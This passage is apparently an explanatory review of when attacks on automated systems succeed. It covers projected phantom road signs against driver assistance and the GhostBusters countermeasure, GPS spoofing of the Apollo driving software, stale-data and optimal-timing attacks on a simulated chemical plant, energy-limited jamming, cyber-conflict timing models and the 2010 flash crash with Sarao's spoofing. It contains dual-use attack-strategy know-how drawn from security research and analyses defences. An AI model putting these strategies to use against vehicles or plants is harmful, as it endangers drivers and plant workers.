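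These tests are strong evidence that a very short input can be enough to mislead a driver assistance system, but weaker evidence about timing, because the researchers worked on closed or private roads and did not need to act at a particular moment. A car that brakes unnecessarily can release its brakes again, so the commitment point comes only when a driver behind can no longer avoid a collision. An attacker who wanted a crash would have to wait until another car was following too closely, much as the attacker in the simulated driving game waited for a corner.

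### Why a car accepts brief evidence

Object detectors make mistakes on single frames. A reflection or a smear on the lens can look like a sign for an instant, and a car that braked every time would be dangerous. One remedy is to wait until the object has appeared in several frames.

A detector that processes 24 frames per second and wrongly reports a stop sign in one frame in a thousand would raise about 86 false alarms an hour. If the errors are independent and the car reacts only to a sign detected in three frames in a row, the rate falls to about one false alarm in 11,600 hours. Real errors often persist for several frames, so a real system needs to wait longer, but a fraction of a second may still be enough.

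Unlike an independent error, a sign that an attacker displays is present in every frame for as long as the attacker shows it, so doubling the number of frames required only forces the attacker to show it for twice as long. The car keeps moving while the system collects those frames. At 100 km/h, it travels about 11.7 metres in 0.42 seconds. The security company Kaspersky calculates that at 60 km/h it travels almost 7 metres in 0.4 seconds and about two metres in 0.125 seconds.

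This distance can matter when, for example, a pedestrian steps into the road 52 metres ahead of a car travelling at 100 km/h. Once the system has confirmed the pedestrian, the brakes slow the car by 8 metres per second every second. This example ignores all other delays.

| Time spent confirming | Distance covered meanwhile | Total stopping distance | Speed on reaching the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
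| 0.125 s | 3.5 m | 51.7 m | Stops just short |
| 0.42 s | 11.7 m | 59.9 m | 40 km/h |
| 1 s | 27.8 m | 76.0 m | 71 km/h |

Lengthening the wait to defeat phantoms makes the car more likely to hit a real pedestrian. Requiring a second sensor to agree also adds risk, because that sensor will sometimes miss a real obstacle. Ben Nassi acknowledged to WIRED that mitigating phantoms involves a trade-off.

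Waiting for confirmation is less risky with signs than with people, who can step out suddenly. Suppose a car at 50 km/h can read a stop sign from 50 metres away and brakes gently, slowing by 3 metres per second every second. It needs 32 metres to stop, which leaves almost 18 metres, or 1.3 seconds, for confirmation. A system could therefore wait longer before reacting to a sign than to a person. In this example, it could ignore the half-second sign in the advertisement and still stop in time for a real one. The attacker could then show the sign for longer, but the driver would be more likely to notice it.

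### Judging the image instead of waiting

Nassi and colleagues proposed examining the image more closely instead of watching it for longer. Their countermeasure, GhostBusters, is a committee of four small neural networks. When the car's detector finds a sign, each network judges one aspect of it:

- **Light:** the brightness of the sign. A projected sign usually gives off more light than a painted one.
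- **Context:** the surroundings, with the sign itself cut out. A sign belongs on a post, for example, and not in the sky.
- **Surface:** the sign in full colour. Bricks or leaves may show through a projection.
- **Depth:** the movement between successive frames. As the car drives, near objects shift more than distant ones, whereas everything on a flat wall shifts together.

Another network combines the four results into a single decision. The researchers trained the system with images from night drives through a city and from drives past signs that they had projected onto nine surfaces. They kept back 5,108 images for testing. Nassi and colleagues report that, at a setting that rejected no real signs, the committee caught 99.4 per cent of the phantoms. A single network trained for the same task caught 97.6 per cent. The committee reduced the average success rate of phantoms against seven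 sign detectors from about 90 per cent to less than 1 per cent.

The committee took 1.2 milliseconds per sign on a desktop graphics card, during which a car at 100 km/h travels about 3 centimetres. It therefore avoids most of the trade-off between confirming a sign and reacting quickly, although the depth network needs an earlier frame for comparison.

The accuracy figures have limits. Even if all 5,108 test images had shown real signs and the committee had wrongly rejected none, the true error rate could still be about one in 1,700, and a car passes a great many signs. The test images also came from the same collection of drives as the training images, so the committee had probably seen the same nine surfaces before. The figures may not apply to a bright television screen, which differs from a projection at night because it is smooth and has no bricks to show through. The networks were also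 trained only to judge road signs, so they would not have helped with the projected pedestrian.

The researchers also attacked the committee with eight methods that used full knowledge of its networks. Under these attacks, the committee was more accurate than any single member, by more than 50 per cent on average. An attacker who projects an image controls its pixels but not the wall behind it. A smooth wall may pass the surface network's check, for instance, but the context network may still flag a sign in the middle of a wall as out of place.

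### What the manufacturers replied

Mobileye executives said the demonstration revealed no exploit, vulnerability or flaw, according to Ars Technica's *Signs from above*. They said the system had seen an image of a street sign and accepted it. In a car that does some of the driving itself, they said, other inputs such as GPS would limit the effect of a false sign.

Tesla told the researchers in October 2020 that Autopilot is only for an attentive driver who has both hands on the wheel and is ready to take over. Yisroel Mirsky, one of the researchers, answered that people don't use it that way. There is some evidence for each side. In the test with false lane markings, the driver did brake and take control, according to *How a $300 projector can fool Tesla’s Autopilot*. The same article, which Cyber@BGU republished from Ars Technica, cites a 2019 survey in which nearly half the drivers thought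 it safe to take their hands off the wheel with Autopilot on. *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023) also stresses the role of drivers and basic safety mechanisms in preventing attacks on cruise control that uses a neural network.

But even an attentive driver needs time to react. Shen and colleagues put the average at more than two seconds, and the stop sign was on the screen for only half a second. The driver can still override the brakes, but by then will see nothing that explains why the car is stopping.

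*Phantom Menace* quotes another objection from Tesla, which declined to comment on the modified car because the researchers had changed its internal configuration to switch on an experimental feature that recognises stop signs. The objection is fair for the stop-sign tests, since a customer's car without the feature might not have reacted at all, but it has no obvious bearing on the projected pedestrian.

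Charlie Miller, then an engineer at the rival self-driving company Cruise, doubted that the attack mattered for fully self-driving cars. He told WIRED that lidar, which measures distances with laser light, would not be susceptible, because changing the picture on a billboard does not change its distance. The Israeli group had not tested any car with lidar. Lidar could reveal that no pedestrian is standing on the road, but it may not fully protect against fake signs, because a car has to read a sign's picture with a camera.

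### Newer cars that remember a sign

More recent tests suggest that a brief image could have a longer effect in newer cars. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four popular models from 2023 and 2024 but did not say which results belonged to which manufacturer. They parked each car, showed it a real sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for 20 to 60 seconds, then drove past the spot. In every trial, three of the cars responded as if the sign were still there. The fourth, which recognised only stop signs, never did.

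Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorisation, because the car stores the sign's position until it has driven past it. Ordinary tracking software keeps a detection for three seconds at most. The design makes sense because a lorry may hide a real sign at any moment, and a new speed limit applies only from the sign onwards.

With such a memory, somebody who wants to make a false sign appear has to succeed only once during the car's approach. Somebody who wants to hide a real sign has to succeed the whole time. Let m be the number of separate chances the car has to memorise a sign, and x the attacker's probability of success at each one. If the chances are independent, the overall probabilities are

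false sign appears: 1 − (1 − x)^m

real sign stays hidden: x^m.

With x = 0.5 and m = 5, the false sign appears 97 per cent of the time, while the real one stays hidden 3 per cent of the time. Averaging over all frames would give 50 per cent for both. In practice the gap is probably smaller, because the same light and the same detector affect every frame, so the chances are not independent.

Stickers designed to hide a sign worked in only 2 of 30 combinations of car, sign and method. Wang and colleagues estimated that one published method would succeed 64 per cent of the time when used to create a false sign and 12 per cent when used to hide a real one. They based these estimates on tests of laboratory detectors that the attacker could not inspect.

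None of these experiments showed a commercial car a false sign or a projection, and none showed it anything for less than a second, so they don't show whether a 2023 car would stop for the half-second sign that stopped the Tesla in 2020. But showing a real sign for one second was enough to affect a car, and the effect lasted for at least a minute afterwards. If a false sign enters the car's memory in the same way, the car could act on it long after the attacker has removed it, and the driver would be even less likely to connect the car's behaviour with the sign.

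### False satellite signals at uncertain moments

Some proposed checks on signs require the car to know where it is. Mobileye mentioned GPS, and Nassi and colleagues suggested comparing each sign with an online map or printing a digitally signed code with the sign's coordinates on it. They warned that false satellite signals could undermine both methods.

Shen and colleagues attacked the Apollo self-driving software through its Kalman filter, which combines position readings to estimate where the car is. The filter follows fixed equations and is not AI, but the car steers by its estimate. The critical window for the attack depends on how uncertain that estimate is. If the filter wrongly places the car too far to the right, the car corrects to the left. An error of about 0.9 metres is enough to take it off a local road, and about 2.4 metres puts it in the opposite lane.

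Ordinary sensor noise creates the vulnerable moments. In an artificial recording without noise, even the strongest attack moved the estimate by less than 8 centimetres. In a real recording, the attack was far more likely to take over the estimate when the laser-based position was uncertain, because the satellite signal was then the only source that still appeared precise.

An attacker in a following car cannot see this uncertainty, but can see how the victim drives. The attacker therefore starts with a constant false shift and rapidly increases it when the victim drifts unusually far from the middle of its lane, which suggests that the filter is vulnerable. Shen and colleagues removed one stage at a time to measure how much each contributes, using a single recording and allowing up to two minutes per attempt.

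| Attack | Car leaves the road | Car enters the opposite lane |
|---|---|---|
| Constant shift, then rapid increase at a vulnerable moment | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| Constant shift only | 14.1% | 7.0% |
| Rapid increase without waiting | 10.1% | 5.0% |
| Random false positions | 3.7% | 0.2% |

Waiting for the right moment made the rapid increase almost ten times as likely to force the car off the road. Attacks that waited took 29 seconds on average, compared with 8 for the few immediate attacks that succeeded. An attacker gains little by waiting against two less accurate filters designed for general robotics, because random false positions forced the car off the road in more than 95 per cent of attempts.

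These results come from recordings and simulation. In a simulator, the complete Apollo system hit a road barrier in one scenario and a stop sign in another, but Shen and colleagues did not attack a real self-driving car, citing cost and the law. Some of their choices, such as assuming perfect laser positioning for five of the six recordings, made the attack harder than it might be on the road. But the highest success rates use the best settings for each recording, which an attacker would not know in advance. With settings chosen from other recordings, the success rate was 84 per cent for leaving the road and 81 per cent for entering the opposite lane.

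Cryptographic authentication would stop an attacker from forging satellite signals, but it would require changes to satellites and receivers, and an attacker could still replay genuine signals. As a quicker measure, Shen and colleagues suggest checking the estimated position against a camera that detects lane markings. Many cars already had such cameras, but the version of Apollo at the time used lane detection only to calibrate its camera. The lane check would stay outside the filter, so a false satellite signal could not cause the filter to discard the lane data as an outlier. The car would still need a rule for when the camera and the estimated position disagree. If the rule is to stop, an attacker who can create a disagreement can stop the car in the road.

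## Industrial controllers and the choice of the moment to strike

The attack on Apollo needed false satellite signals. A factory controller can also make bad decisions from readings that are accurate but out of date, so an attacker may only need to block new ones. Krotofil, Cárdenas and colleagues (2014), in *CPS*, studied how much the damage depends on when the attacker blocks them.

They used the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulation based on a real chemical plant. It makes two liquid products from four gases and has 12 valves and 41 measurements. Its controllers are not AI and have learned nothing from data. Each one compares a reading with a target, called the set point, and adjusts the plant by a fixed formula:

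adjustment = a × (current gap) + b × (sum of all gaps so far).

### Acting on the last reading

A controller of this kind keeps the latest reading in memory until a new one replaces it. If an attacker blocks the sensor's signal, the controller reuses the last reading, which engineers call stale data, in every cycle.

Suppose a heated tank has a set point of 50 degrees, and an attacker blocks the signal so that the controller keeps using the last reading. If that reading was exactly 50, the controller leaves the heater as it is. If it was 49.9, the controller keeps adding a little heat however hot the tank gets, because the last reading stays below the set point. If it was 49, the heat rises ten times as fast. If it was 51, the controller cools the tank, which may do no harm.

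The direction also mattered in the simulated plant. Blocking the reactor's pressure signal at its lowest reading forced a shutdown after 8.6 hours on average, while blocking it at its highest never did. *Timing of Cyber-Physical Attacks on Process Control Systems* (Krotofil, Cardenas and Angrishi, 2014) compared well-timed blocking with blocking at random moments. A well-timed block of the reactor's level sensor forced a shutdown in about two hours, while a block that started at random had to last at least seven hours to succeed 75 per cent of the time. For the sensor on the supply of gas A, random timing almost never worked.

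The attack has to start within a brief critical window, but it is persistent because the attacker must then keep the signal blocked for hours.

Related papers study different kinds of interference. Krotofil, Cárdenas and colleagues (2014), in *Vulnerabilities of cyber-physical systems to stale data*, also consider blocking the controller's commands to the plant. Nauta, in *Stealthy Delay Attacks for Cyber-Physical Systems*, studies an attacker who delays the controller's operations without changing any data.

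### Strike now or wait

The attacker wants to freeze an extreme reading but sees the readings one at a time. Striking early risks missing a better chance later, but if the attacker waits, a better chance may never come, or someone may discover the intrusion first.

The best-choice problem, or secretary problem, is a simplified version of choosing when to strike. A manager interviews a known number of applicants in random order and must accept or reject each one on the spot. The manager can rank the applicants seen so far, cannot call anyone back, and counts anything but the best as a failure. The best strategy is to reject the first 37 per cent and then accept the first applicant who is better than all of them.

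To see where the number comes from, let x be the share of applicants the manager lets pass. The best applicant is equally likely to be at any position t, where t runs from 0 to 1. If t is later than x, the manager gets that far only if the best of all the earlier applicants was among those let pass, which has probability x/t. Adding this up over all positions from x to 1 gives

probability of success = x ln(1/x).

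The probability of success is highest when x = 1/e, or about 37 per cent, and is then also about 37 per cent. It is 23 per cent if only 10 per cent are allowed to pass, and 35 per cent if half are.

Krotofil and colleagues simulated an attacker who had 48 hours to choose when to strike and received 2,000 readings an hour. They compared the 37 per cent rule with two alternatives. The first is the same rule with a much shorter learning phase, based on a later result for values that follow certain common distributions. The second is an outlier test, which takes the first reading unusually far from the average.

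| Rule | Average error in picking the most extreme reading | Average time until the attacker strikes | Runs in which no reading qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 per cent rule | 13.8% | 27.2 hours | 37.8% |
| Shorter learning phase | 31.3% | 9.6 hours | 3.4% |
| Outlier test | 36.9% | 21.0 hours | 3.9% |

The 37 per cent rule picked the most extreme readings but often picked nothing. If the most extreme reading comes during the learning phase, which happens 37 per cent of the time in a random order, no later reading can beat it, and the attacker must settle for the last reading or give up.

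Choosing a worse moment delays the shutdown more for some sensors than for others. For the flow of finished product out of the plant's last column, freezing the sensor at its highest reading, picked in hindsight, caused a shutdown after 1.3 hours. The 37 per cent rule took 2.4 hours, the shorter learning phase 3.1 and the outlier test 7.1. For reactor pressure, all three rules took between 8.2 and 8.5 hours, about the same as the choice made in hindsight.

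The best-choice problem is an imperfect model of the plant because it assumes that readings come in random order. A temperature that is rising now will probably still be rising a moment later, so an attacker who takes the first reading above the mark may strike well before the peak. Krotofil and colleagues tried waiting until the trend turned, which helped with smooth signals but not with noisy ones. Noise looks like a turn, and by the time it has been averaged out, the peak has passed.

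A manager who accepts only the best applicant has a reason to watch for a long time, but an attacker also has a different goal and can often do enough damage by striking at a reading that is merely good. Krotofil and colleagues therefore expect cautious attackers to prefer a shorter wait, since every extra hour gives defenders another chance to find them.

### Which sensors to protect first

The time from the start of the block to the shutdown shows which sensors matter most. When the moment to start the block was chosen in hindsight, this time ranged from 39 minutes for reactor temperature to about 22 hours for the supply of gas A, and the attack on gas A still succeeded in only five runs. Blocking either of two other sensors never caused a shutdown.

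These times are the protection times in Schwartau's inequality, and the plant's owner can also use them to work out how fast to respond. A team that needs an hour in total to detect an attack and react would be fast enough for most of the sensors, but not for reactor temperature. If the attacker has also disabled the plant's safety systems, a late response results in an accident instead of an emergency shutdown.

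Basing such a deadline on an average is risky, however. In the study of random timing, Krotofil and colleagues froze the most extreme values from a set of 20 runs rather than the extremes of each run. The time for reactor temperature was then 22 minutes, and the time for the supply of another gas, C, was 17 minutes instead of 63. The difference is probably due mainly to the more extreme values.

The state of the plant also matters. Most of the simulations included a disturbance in the reactor's feed, which the controllers could absorb but which made the readings swing. Without the disturbance, the readings stayed close to their set points. Blocking the sensor for gas A never caused a shutdown under these steadier conditions, and blocking three other sensors took more than twice as long to cause one. Operators should therefore treat a lost signal as more urgent during a disturbance, when they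 may be busy with other things.

An attacker also has to learn how the particular plant behaves, often by making small changes and watching what happens. Krotofil and colleagues point out that process-monitoring software can detect these tests. The ranking of sensors applies only to one way of controlling the plant, so each site would need its own. *Identifying Near-Optimal Single-Shot Attacks on ICSs with Limited Process Knowledge* (2022) addresses this problem with attacks on every relevant sensor in the same simulated plant under two control strategies.

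A controller could raise an alarm when a reading is too old. But many industrial devices save bandwidth by reporting a value only when it has changed significantly, so an old reading may only mean that the value has barely changed.

### Jamming with limited energy

A controller or monitor needs to know whether its latest reading is still right, and the age of the reading does not settle this. The *age of information* is the time since the sender produced the latest update that arrived. It grows even if nothing has changed. Maatouk, Kriouile and colleagues (2019), in *The Age of Incorrect Information*, proposed a measure that is zero while the monitor's information is correct. Otherwise it equals the time since the information was last correct:

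age of incorrect information = t − V,

where t is the current time and V the last moment at which the monitor was right.

Suppose a monitor receives a reading at noon showing that a machine is at its normal temperature, and the machine starts to overheat at 12:06. At 12:05, the age of information is five minutes and the age of incorrect information is zero. At 12:10, the first is ten minutes and the second is four. The age of incorrect information keeps rising for as long as the machine overheats unnoticed, whereas a measure that records only whether the monitor is right or wrong has the same value in the first minute as in the hundredth.

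A radio jammer with limited energy decides in every time slot whether to jam, whereas the attacker in the chemical plant chooses one moment and then keeps blocking. Kriouile, Assaad and colleagues modelled such a jammer in *Optimal Denial-of-Service Attacks Against Status Updating* (2024). Its reward in each slot is the current age, minus a fixed penalty if it jams. They proved that, for both kinds of age, the best policy is to jam whenever the age is at or above a threshold and stay silent otherwise. The preference threshold used against game-playing agents works similarly, but it is a rule of thumb with no proof that it is the best policy.

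The threshold exists because an update that gets through resets the age to zero. The higher the age, the more the attacker loses from a reset, and the more useful it is to jam a slot. Jamming while the age is low, in order to drive it up, did worse in the simulations than jamming while it is high. The attacker can save energy by waiting, because an unreliable channel sometimes loses several updates in a row by itself.

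In the first model, the attacker knows whether the monitor is currently right. *Optimal Denial-of-Service Attacks Against Partially-Observable Real-Time Monitoring Systems* (Kriouile, Assaad and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. Its attacker intercepts the monitor's acknowledgements, which show only whether each update arrived, and so must use the expected age of incorrect information. The attacker's best policy still has a threshold.

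Suppose a machine switches between two states in 10 per cent of slots, the channel delivers 90 per cent of updates, and 90 per cent of jamming attempts work. If the penalty for jamming one slot equals the value of 1.6 slots of age to the attacker, then under the formulas the attacker should jam all the time. At a penalty of 2, the attacker should wait until the channel has lost two updates in a row, and jams in about 9 per cent of slots. Above a penalty of about 4.5, jamming is never worthwhile. This limit exists because a monitor that receives no updates is still right about half the time, so the expected age levels off, in this example at five slots.

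A jammer that can recharge still benefits from waiting. In *Harvest and Jam*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a jammer that collects energy from sources around it, such as sunlight. They proved that the best jamming power on each channel never falls as the time since the last received reading grows, and illustrated this with two simulated power networks.

*On the Role of Age and Semantics of Information in Remote Estimation* (2025) shows that the sender's best policy for transmitting updates also has thresholds, which depend on the current error and the age of the information. But if the sender transmits only when the monitor is wrong, anyone listening can tell when the monitor is wrong. Kriouile and colleagues therefore have the sender transmit in every slot, which uses more energy but hides whether the monitor is right.

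These proofs depend on simple models in which the machine has only two states, the attacker knows how reliable the channel is, and every kind of wrong information is equally harmful. In the chemical plant, however, a reading frozen above the set point could be harmless while one frozen below it was dangerous. Maatouk and colleagues' general definition can give larger errors more weight, but the jamming proofs use the simpler version.

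### When to use a secret means of attack

Governments face a slower version of the same problem. A state that knows of a secret flaw in a rival's computers can use it now or save it for a crisis. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, modelled this choice, which people make and not a decision system. They describe a means of attack by two probabilities:

- **Stealth (S):** the probability that it will still work in the next period if the attacker uses it now.
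- **Persistence (P):** the probability that it will still work in the next period if the attacker does not use it now. The word has nothing to do with persistent attacks.

The attacker sets a threshold T and uses the means only when the stakes are at least T. Let p be the probability that the stakes reach T in a given period, G the average stakes when they do, and w a discount for later gains, set at 0.9. The value V of the means is then

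V = p(G + wSV) + (1 − p)wPV.

The first part covers periods in which the attacker uses it, and the second those in which the attacker waits. Solving for V gives

V = pG / (1 − wP + pw(P − S)).

In Axelrod and Iliev's example, a die roll sets the stakes, so each value from 1 to 6 is equally likely. With P = 0.8 and S = 0.4, using the resource every time gives a value of 5.47, waiting for stakes of at least 3 gives 5.77, and waiting for at least 5 gives 4.58. The best threshold is therefore 3.

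| Persistence | Stealth | Best threshold | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 1 | 3.66 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 3 | 4.29 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 3 | 5.77 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 2 | 7.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 1 | 9.46 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 4 | 7.69 |

High stealth favours early use, because the attacker can probably use the means again. High persistence favours waiting, because the means will probably still work later. Rare but very high stakes also favour waiting. For example, if the six stakes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the best threshold with persistence P = 0.8 and stealth S = 0.4 moves from the third-lowest stake to the fourth.

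The model assumes that the stakes in one period are independent of those in the next. But a crisis often builds over weeks, and an attacker who sees it growing has a reason to wait that the model leaves out. Axelrod and Iliev acknowledge that this dependence matters over very short intervals, which are the ones relevant to transient attacks. The best-choice problem has the same weakness when an attacker applies it to a rising temperature.

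Persistence is also difficult to estimate. Axelrod and Iliev consider it low for Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, because the worm relied on four previously unknown software flaws. But they also cite evidence that other people rediscovered only 3 to 5 per cent of browser flaws within three years. If that rate applied to the four flaws independently, the chance that nobody else found any of them in three years would be at least 81 per cent. The number of flaws is therefore weak evidence of low persistence, although changes at the plant could still have made the worm useless.

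Axelrod and Iliev's four historical cases illustrate their model more than they test it, because the stakes, stealth and persistence were estimated after the events. They count Stuxnet, an Iranian attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco and Chinese industrial espionage as consistent with the model. The fourth case, which involves no computers, is China's halt to exports of rare-earth materials during a dispute with Japan in 2010. China controlled 97 per cent of these exports and could probably have kept that power for years, but using it prompted other countries to invest in their own production. Axelrod and Iliev conclude from the model that China acted too early and should have waited for higher stakes, but the case could equally be evidence against the model as a description of what states do.

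The model also leaves out the defender's response, but it still implies that two common defences affect timing differently. Faster patching lowers persistence, which encourages attackers to strike early, even for small gains. Better detection lowers stealth, which makes a means of attack less valuable but encourages attackers to save it for a crisis. In the die example with P = 0.8, cutting stealth from 0.7 to 0.1 more than halves the value but raises the threshold from 1 to 3. A quiet period is therefore poor evidence that a system is secure, since an attacker may already have a way in and be waiting for the stakes to rise.

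## The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, trading programs in the United States created a vulnerable moment by reacting to one another, whereas in the earlier cases an attacker looked or waited for one. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and recovered almost all of them in the next fifteen minutes. No economic news explained the fall. Almost five years later, the authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a London trader who had been placing false orders that day. Several economists doubt that these orders caused the crash.

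The main program in the official account of the crash followed a fixed rule and was not AI. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) point out in *The Flash Crash* that analysts cannot inspect the other programs that were trading, so outsiders don't know whether any of them used AI.

### Orders, contracts and liquidity

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. A futures contract is an agreement to trade something at a fixed price on a later date, but the two sides of an E-mini settle the difference between the agreed price and the index in cash instead of delivering shares. One contract is worth $50 times the index, or roughly $55,000 on that day. The price moves in ticks of 0.25 index points, each worth $12.50 per contract. A fund that owns shares can sell E-minis as insurance, because the seller gains if the market falls.

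The order book lists the offers to buy and sell that nobody has yet accepted. Suppose buyers want 300 contracts at 1,100.00 and another 400 at 1,099.75. Someone who sells 500 at once uses up the first group and part of the second, and the price falls by one tick. If there were only ten contracts at each price, the same sale would push the price down 49 ticks, or about 12 points. The first market has more *liquidity*, which is the ability to trade a large amount without moving the price much.

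High-frequency traders use programs that buy and sell many times a second. They earn a little on each trade and try not to hold many contracts at once.

### The fall and the recovery

Staff of two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published a joint report in September 2010. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes it at length. According to the report, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, as insurance for shares it owned. The program had a target of selling 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly the 75,000 would be sold.

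The timetable below combines the report with figures from Aldrich and colleagues and from the 2010 version of the paper by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, who revised it in 2014.

| Time in New York | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The program starts selling in a market that is already falling and short of buyers |
| About 2:42 | The E-mini begins an abrupt fall of nearly 5 per cent in three and a half minutes |
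| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade more than 27,000 contracts, largely with one another |
| 2:45:28 | Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, under 1 per cent of the number that morning, and the exchange pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price soon starts to rise |
| 2:46 to 2:50 | Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fall from $39.98 to one cent and return to $39.51 |
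| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back to its earlier price |

The program had sold about 35,000 contracts when the pause began. The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), replied that all 75,000 of the program's contracts were only 1.3 per cent of the day's volume, and less than 9 per cent of the volume while the program was running. The figures are correct but less reassuring than they look, because much of that volume was the same contracts changing hands repeatedly.

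### How trading volume misled the program

A rule based on volume is sensible in ordinary conditions. Heavy trading usually means many people want to buy, so a large seller can sell faster without pushing the price down.

If 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program tries to sell 900 in the next. If fast traders pass contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 20,000, it tries to sell 1,800, even though no more people want to own them. The regulators' joint report describes this feedback, in which the program fed its orders into the market faster as the volume rose.

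A simple model shows when the feedback becomes dangerous. Let B be the volume that would occur each minute without the program, and let each contract the program sells lead to k contracts of trading in total, because the buyer resells it, the next buyer does the same, and so on. The volume in minute t is then

Vₜ = B + 0.09k × Vₜ₋₁.

If 0.09k is less than 1, the volume settles at B / (1 − 0.09k). With B at 10,000, the results are as follows.

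| Trades per contract sold (k) | Volume per minute | Program's sales per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,989 | 989 |
| 5 | 18,182 | 1,636 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 9,000 |
| 12 | Keeps growing, eventually by about 8 per cent a minute | Keeps growing at the same rate |

Once k exceeds about 11, the feedback continues until the program has nothing left to sell. It's hard to say how large k was on the day. Total volume over the 36 minutes of fall and recovery was 14 times the size of the program, according to the earlier version of Kirilenko and colleagues' paper. But that total includes trades that would have happened anyway and trades that other sellers set off, so k was smaller than 14 and may well have been below 11.

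The program was also not the only large seller. During the fall, accounts that mainly sold that day had net sales of about 84,000 contracts, including the program's 35,000. Accounts that mainly bought took only about 50,000, so other traders had to hold the remaining 34,000 for a while.

### What the fast traders did

Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade, including the accounts on both sides. They classified traders by their behaviour on the three days before the crash. Of more than 15,000 accounts, 16 counted as high-frequency traders, because they traded most often and kept their holdings small compared with the amounts they traded. These accounts made up about 34 per cent of trading volume on those three days and 29 per cent on the day of the crash.

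As a group, they never held more than about 4,000 contracts. Slower accounts of the same kind, which the paper calls market makers, never held more than 1,500. The two groups could therefore absorb only a small part of the 34,000. Most of them went to traders who were probably selling shares at the same time to cover their risk, which spread the fall from the futures market to the stock market.

The high-frequency traders bought about 3,000 contracts in the first ten minutes. Shortly before the pause, they aggressively sold about 2,000, and the price fell further. By then, many of the buyers were other high-frequency traders, who also wanted to resell quickly. In the 14 seconds before the pause, high-frequency traders accounted for about 49 per cent of trading, but their combined holdings changed by only about 200 contracts. The earlier paper calls this rapid passing of contracts between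 them the "hot potato" effect.

The fast traders did not need to change their strategy to do this. The link between price movements and their holdings was statistically about the same during the fall as on the previous days, whereas for the slower market makers it changed. A program that sells whenever it holds a few thousand contracts does little harm while other people want to buy, but on 6 May the same behaviour added to the fall.

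The earlier paper also describes how fast traders speed up price changes. If buy orders for only 100 contracts remain at 1,000.00, fast traders sell to those buyers and immediately offer to buy at 999.75. If the price keeps falling, they buy the contracts back one tick lower and make $1,250 in total. On the three ordinary days, high-frequency traders initiated about 55 per cent of the last 100 contracts sold before the price dropped by a tick, compared with 34 per cent of such sales overall. In a calm market, this brings a price change forward by a few milliseconds. In a falling market, it uses up the remaining buy orders faster and makes it riskier for slower traders to place new ones.

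Kirilenko and colleagues concluded in 2014 that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. The records support this conclusion, but they contain only completed trades, so they do not show which traders withdrew their buy orders as the price fell. Those withdrawals may have mattered as much as the selling.

### Sarao's false orders

*Spoofing* means placing an order while intending to cancel it before anyone accepts it. A large false order to sell makes supply look greater than it is. Other traders, or their programs, may lower their prices in response, and the spoofer can then buy at the lower price and cancel the false order.

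Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to wire fraud and to one count of spoofing for orders placed in March 2014. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016), he admitted gaining at least $12.9 million from four techniques over about five years. In one, a program placed around five large sell orders slightly above the lowest asking price. Whenever the market moved, it moved the orders too, usually in less than half a second, so that they weren't filled.

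Sarao used this program for more than four hours and 25 minutes in total on the day of the crash, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016). The program changed its orders more than 81,000 times, about five times a second, but only 81 contracts were traded. The orders were worth $170 million to more than $200 million and made up 20 to 29 per cent of the sell side of the order book before Sarao cancelled them at 2:40 p.m. New York time.

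By the definitions used for the other cases, this was a persistent attack, because the false picture lasted for hours. Sarao's quickest technique, however, was transient. He placed false orders at the best price, each for 2,000 contracts, the largest size the exchange allowed, and traded on the other side while the false order was visible or within a second of cancelling it. He cancelled most of these orders within two seconds. About 802 of them earned him $1.88 million, or around $2,350 each, which equals a one-tick gain on 188 contracts. The commitment point came when another trader accepted Sarao's genuine order, because cancelling the false one afterwards did not undo that trade.

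### Whether the false orders caused the crash

When it announced its charges, the CFTC (2015) alleged that Sarao had run his program for more than two hours immediately before the fall, and that this contributed to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders, which in turn contributed to the crash. The criminal complaint, excerpted in BrokeAndBroker's *FULL TEXT Criminal Complaint in USA v. Sarao Flash Crash Case*, made a similarly limited allegation that the imbalance was one of several causes. The finance professor Terrence Hendershott supported the CFTC's position in a declaration quoted in FindKnowDo's *CFTC Publishes Appendix to Motion against Nav Sarao*. Sarao later admitted contributing to the imbalance, which is not the same as admitting that he caused the crash.

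Aldrich and colleagues consider it highly unlikely that he did. They reconstructed the E-mini's order book to the millisecond and confirmed that sell orders had built up in the hour before the crash, but only at prices some distance from the best one. On a number of sample days, they found that such distant imbalances did little or nothing to predict price changes. In their view, the nervous market and the fund's selling program are enough to explain the crash. They also cite others, including Pirrong, and Clearfield and Weatherall, who doubted that such a small trader could have had so large an effect.

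The timing also counts somewhat against the CFTC's account, because Sarao cancelled the layered orders about two minutes before the abrupt part of the fall. He had also allegedly used the same program on more than 400 trading days, and the market did not normally crash on those days. Neither point is decisive, since the false orders could have driven buyers away earlier in the afternoon, and the market was unusually weak that day.

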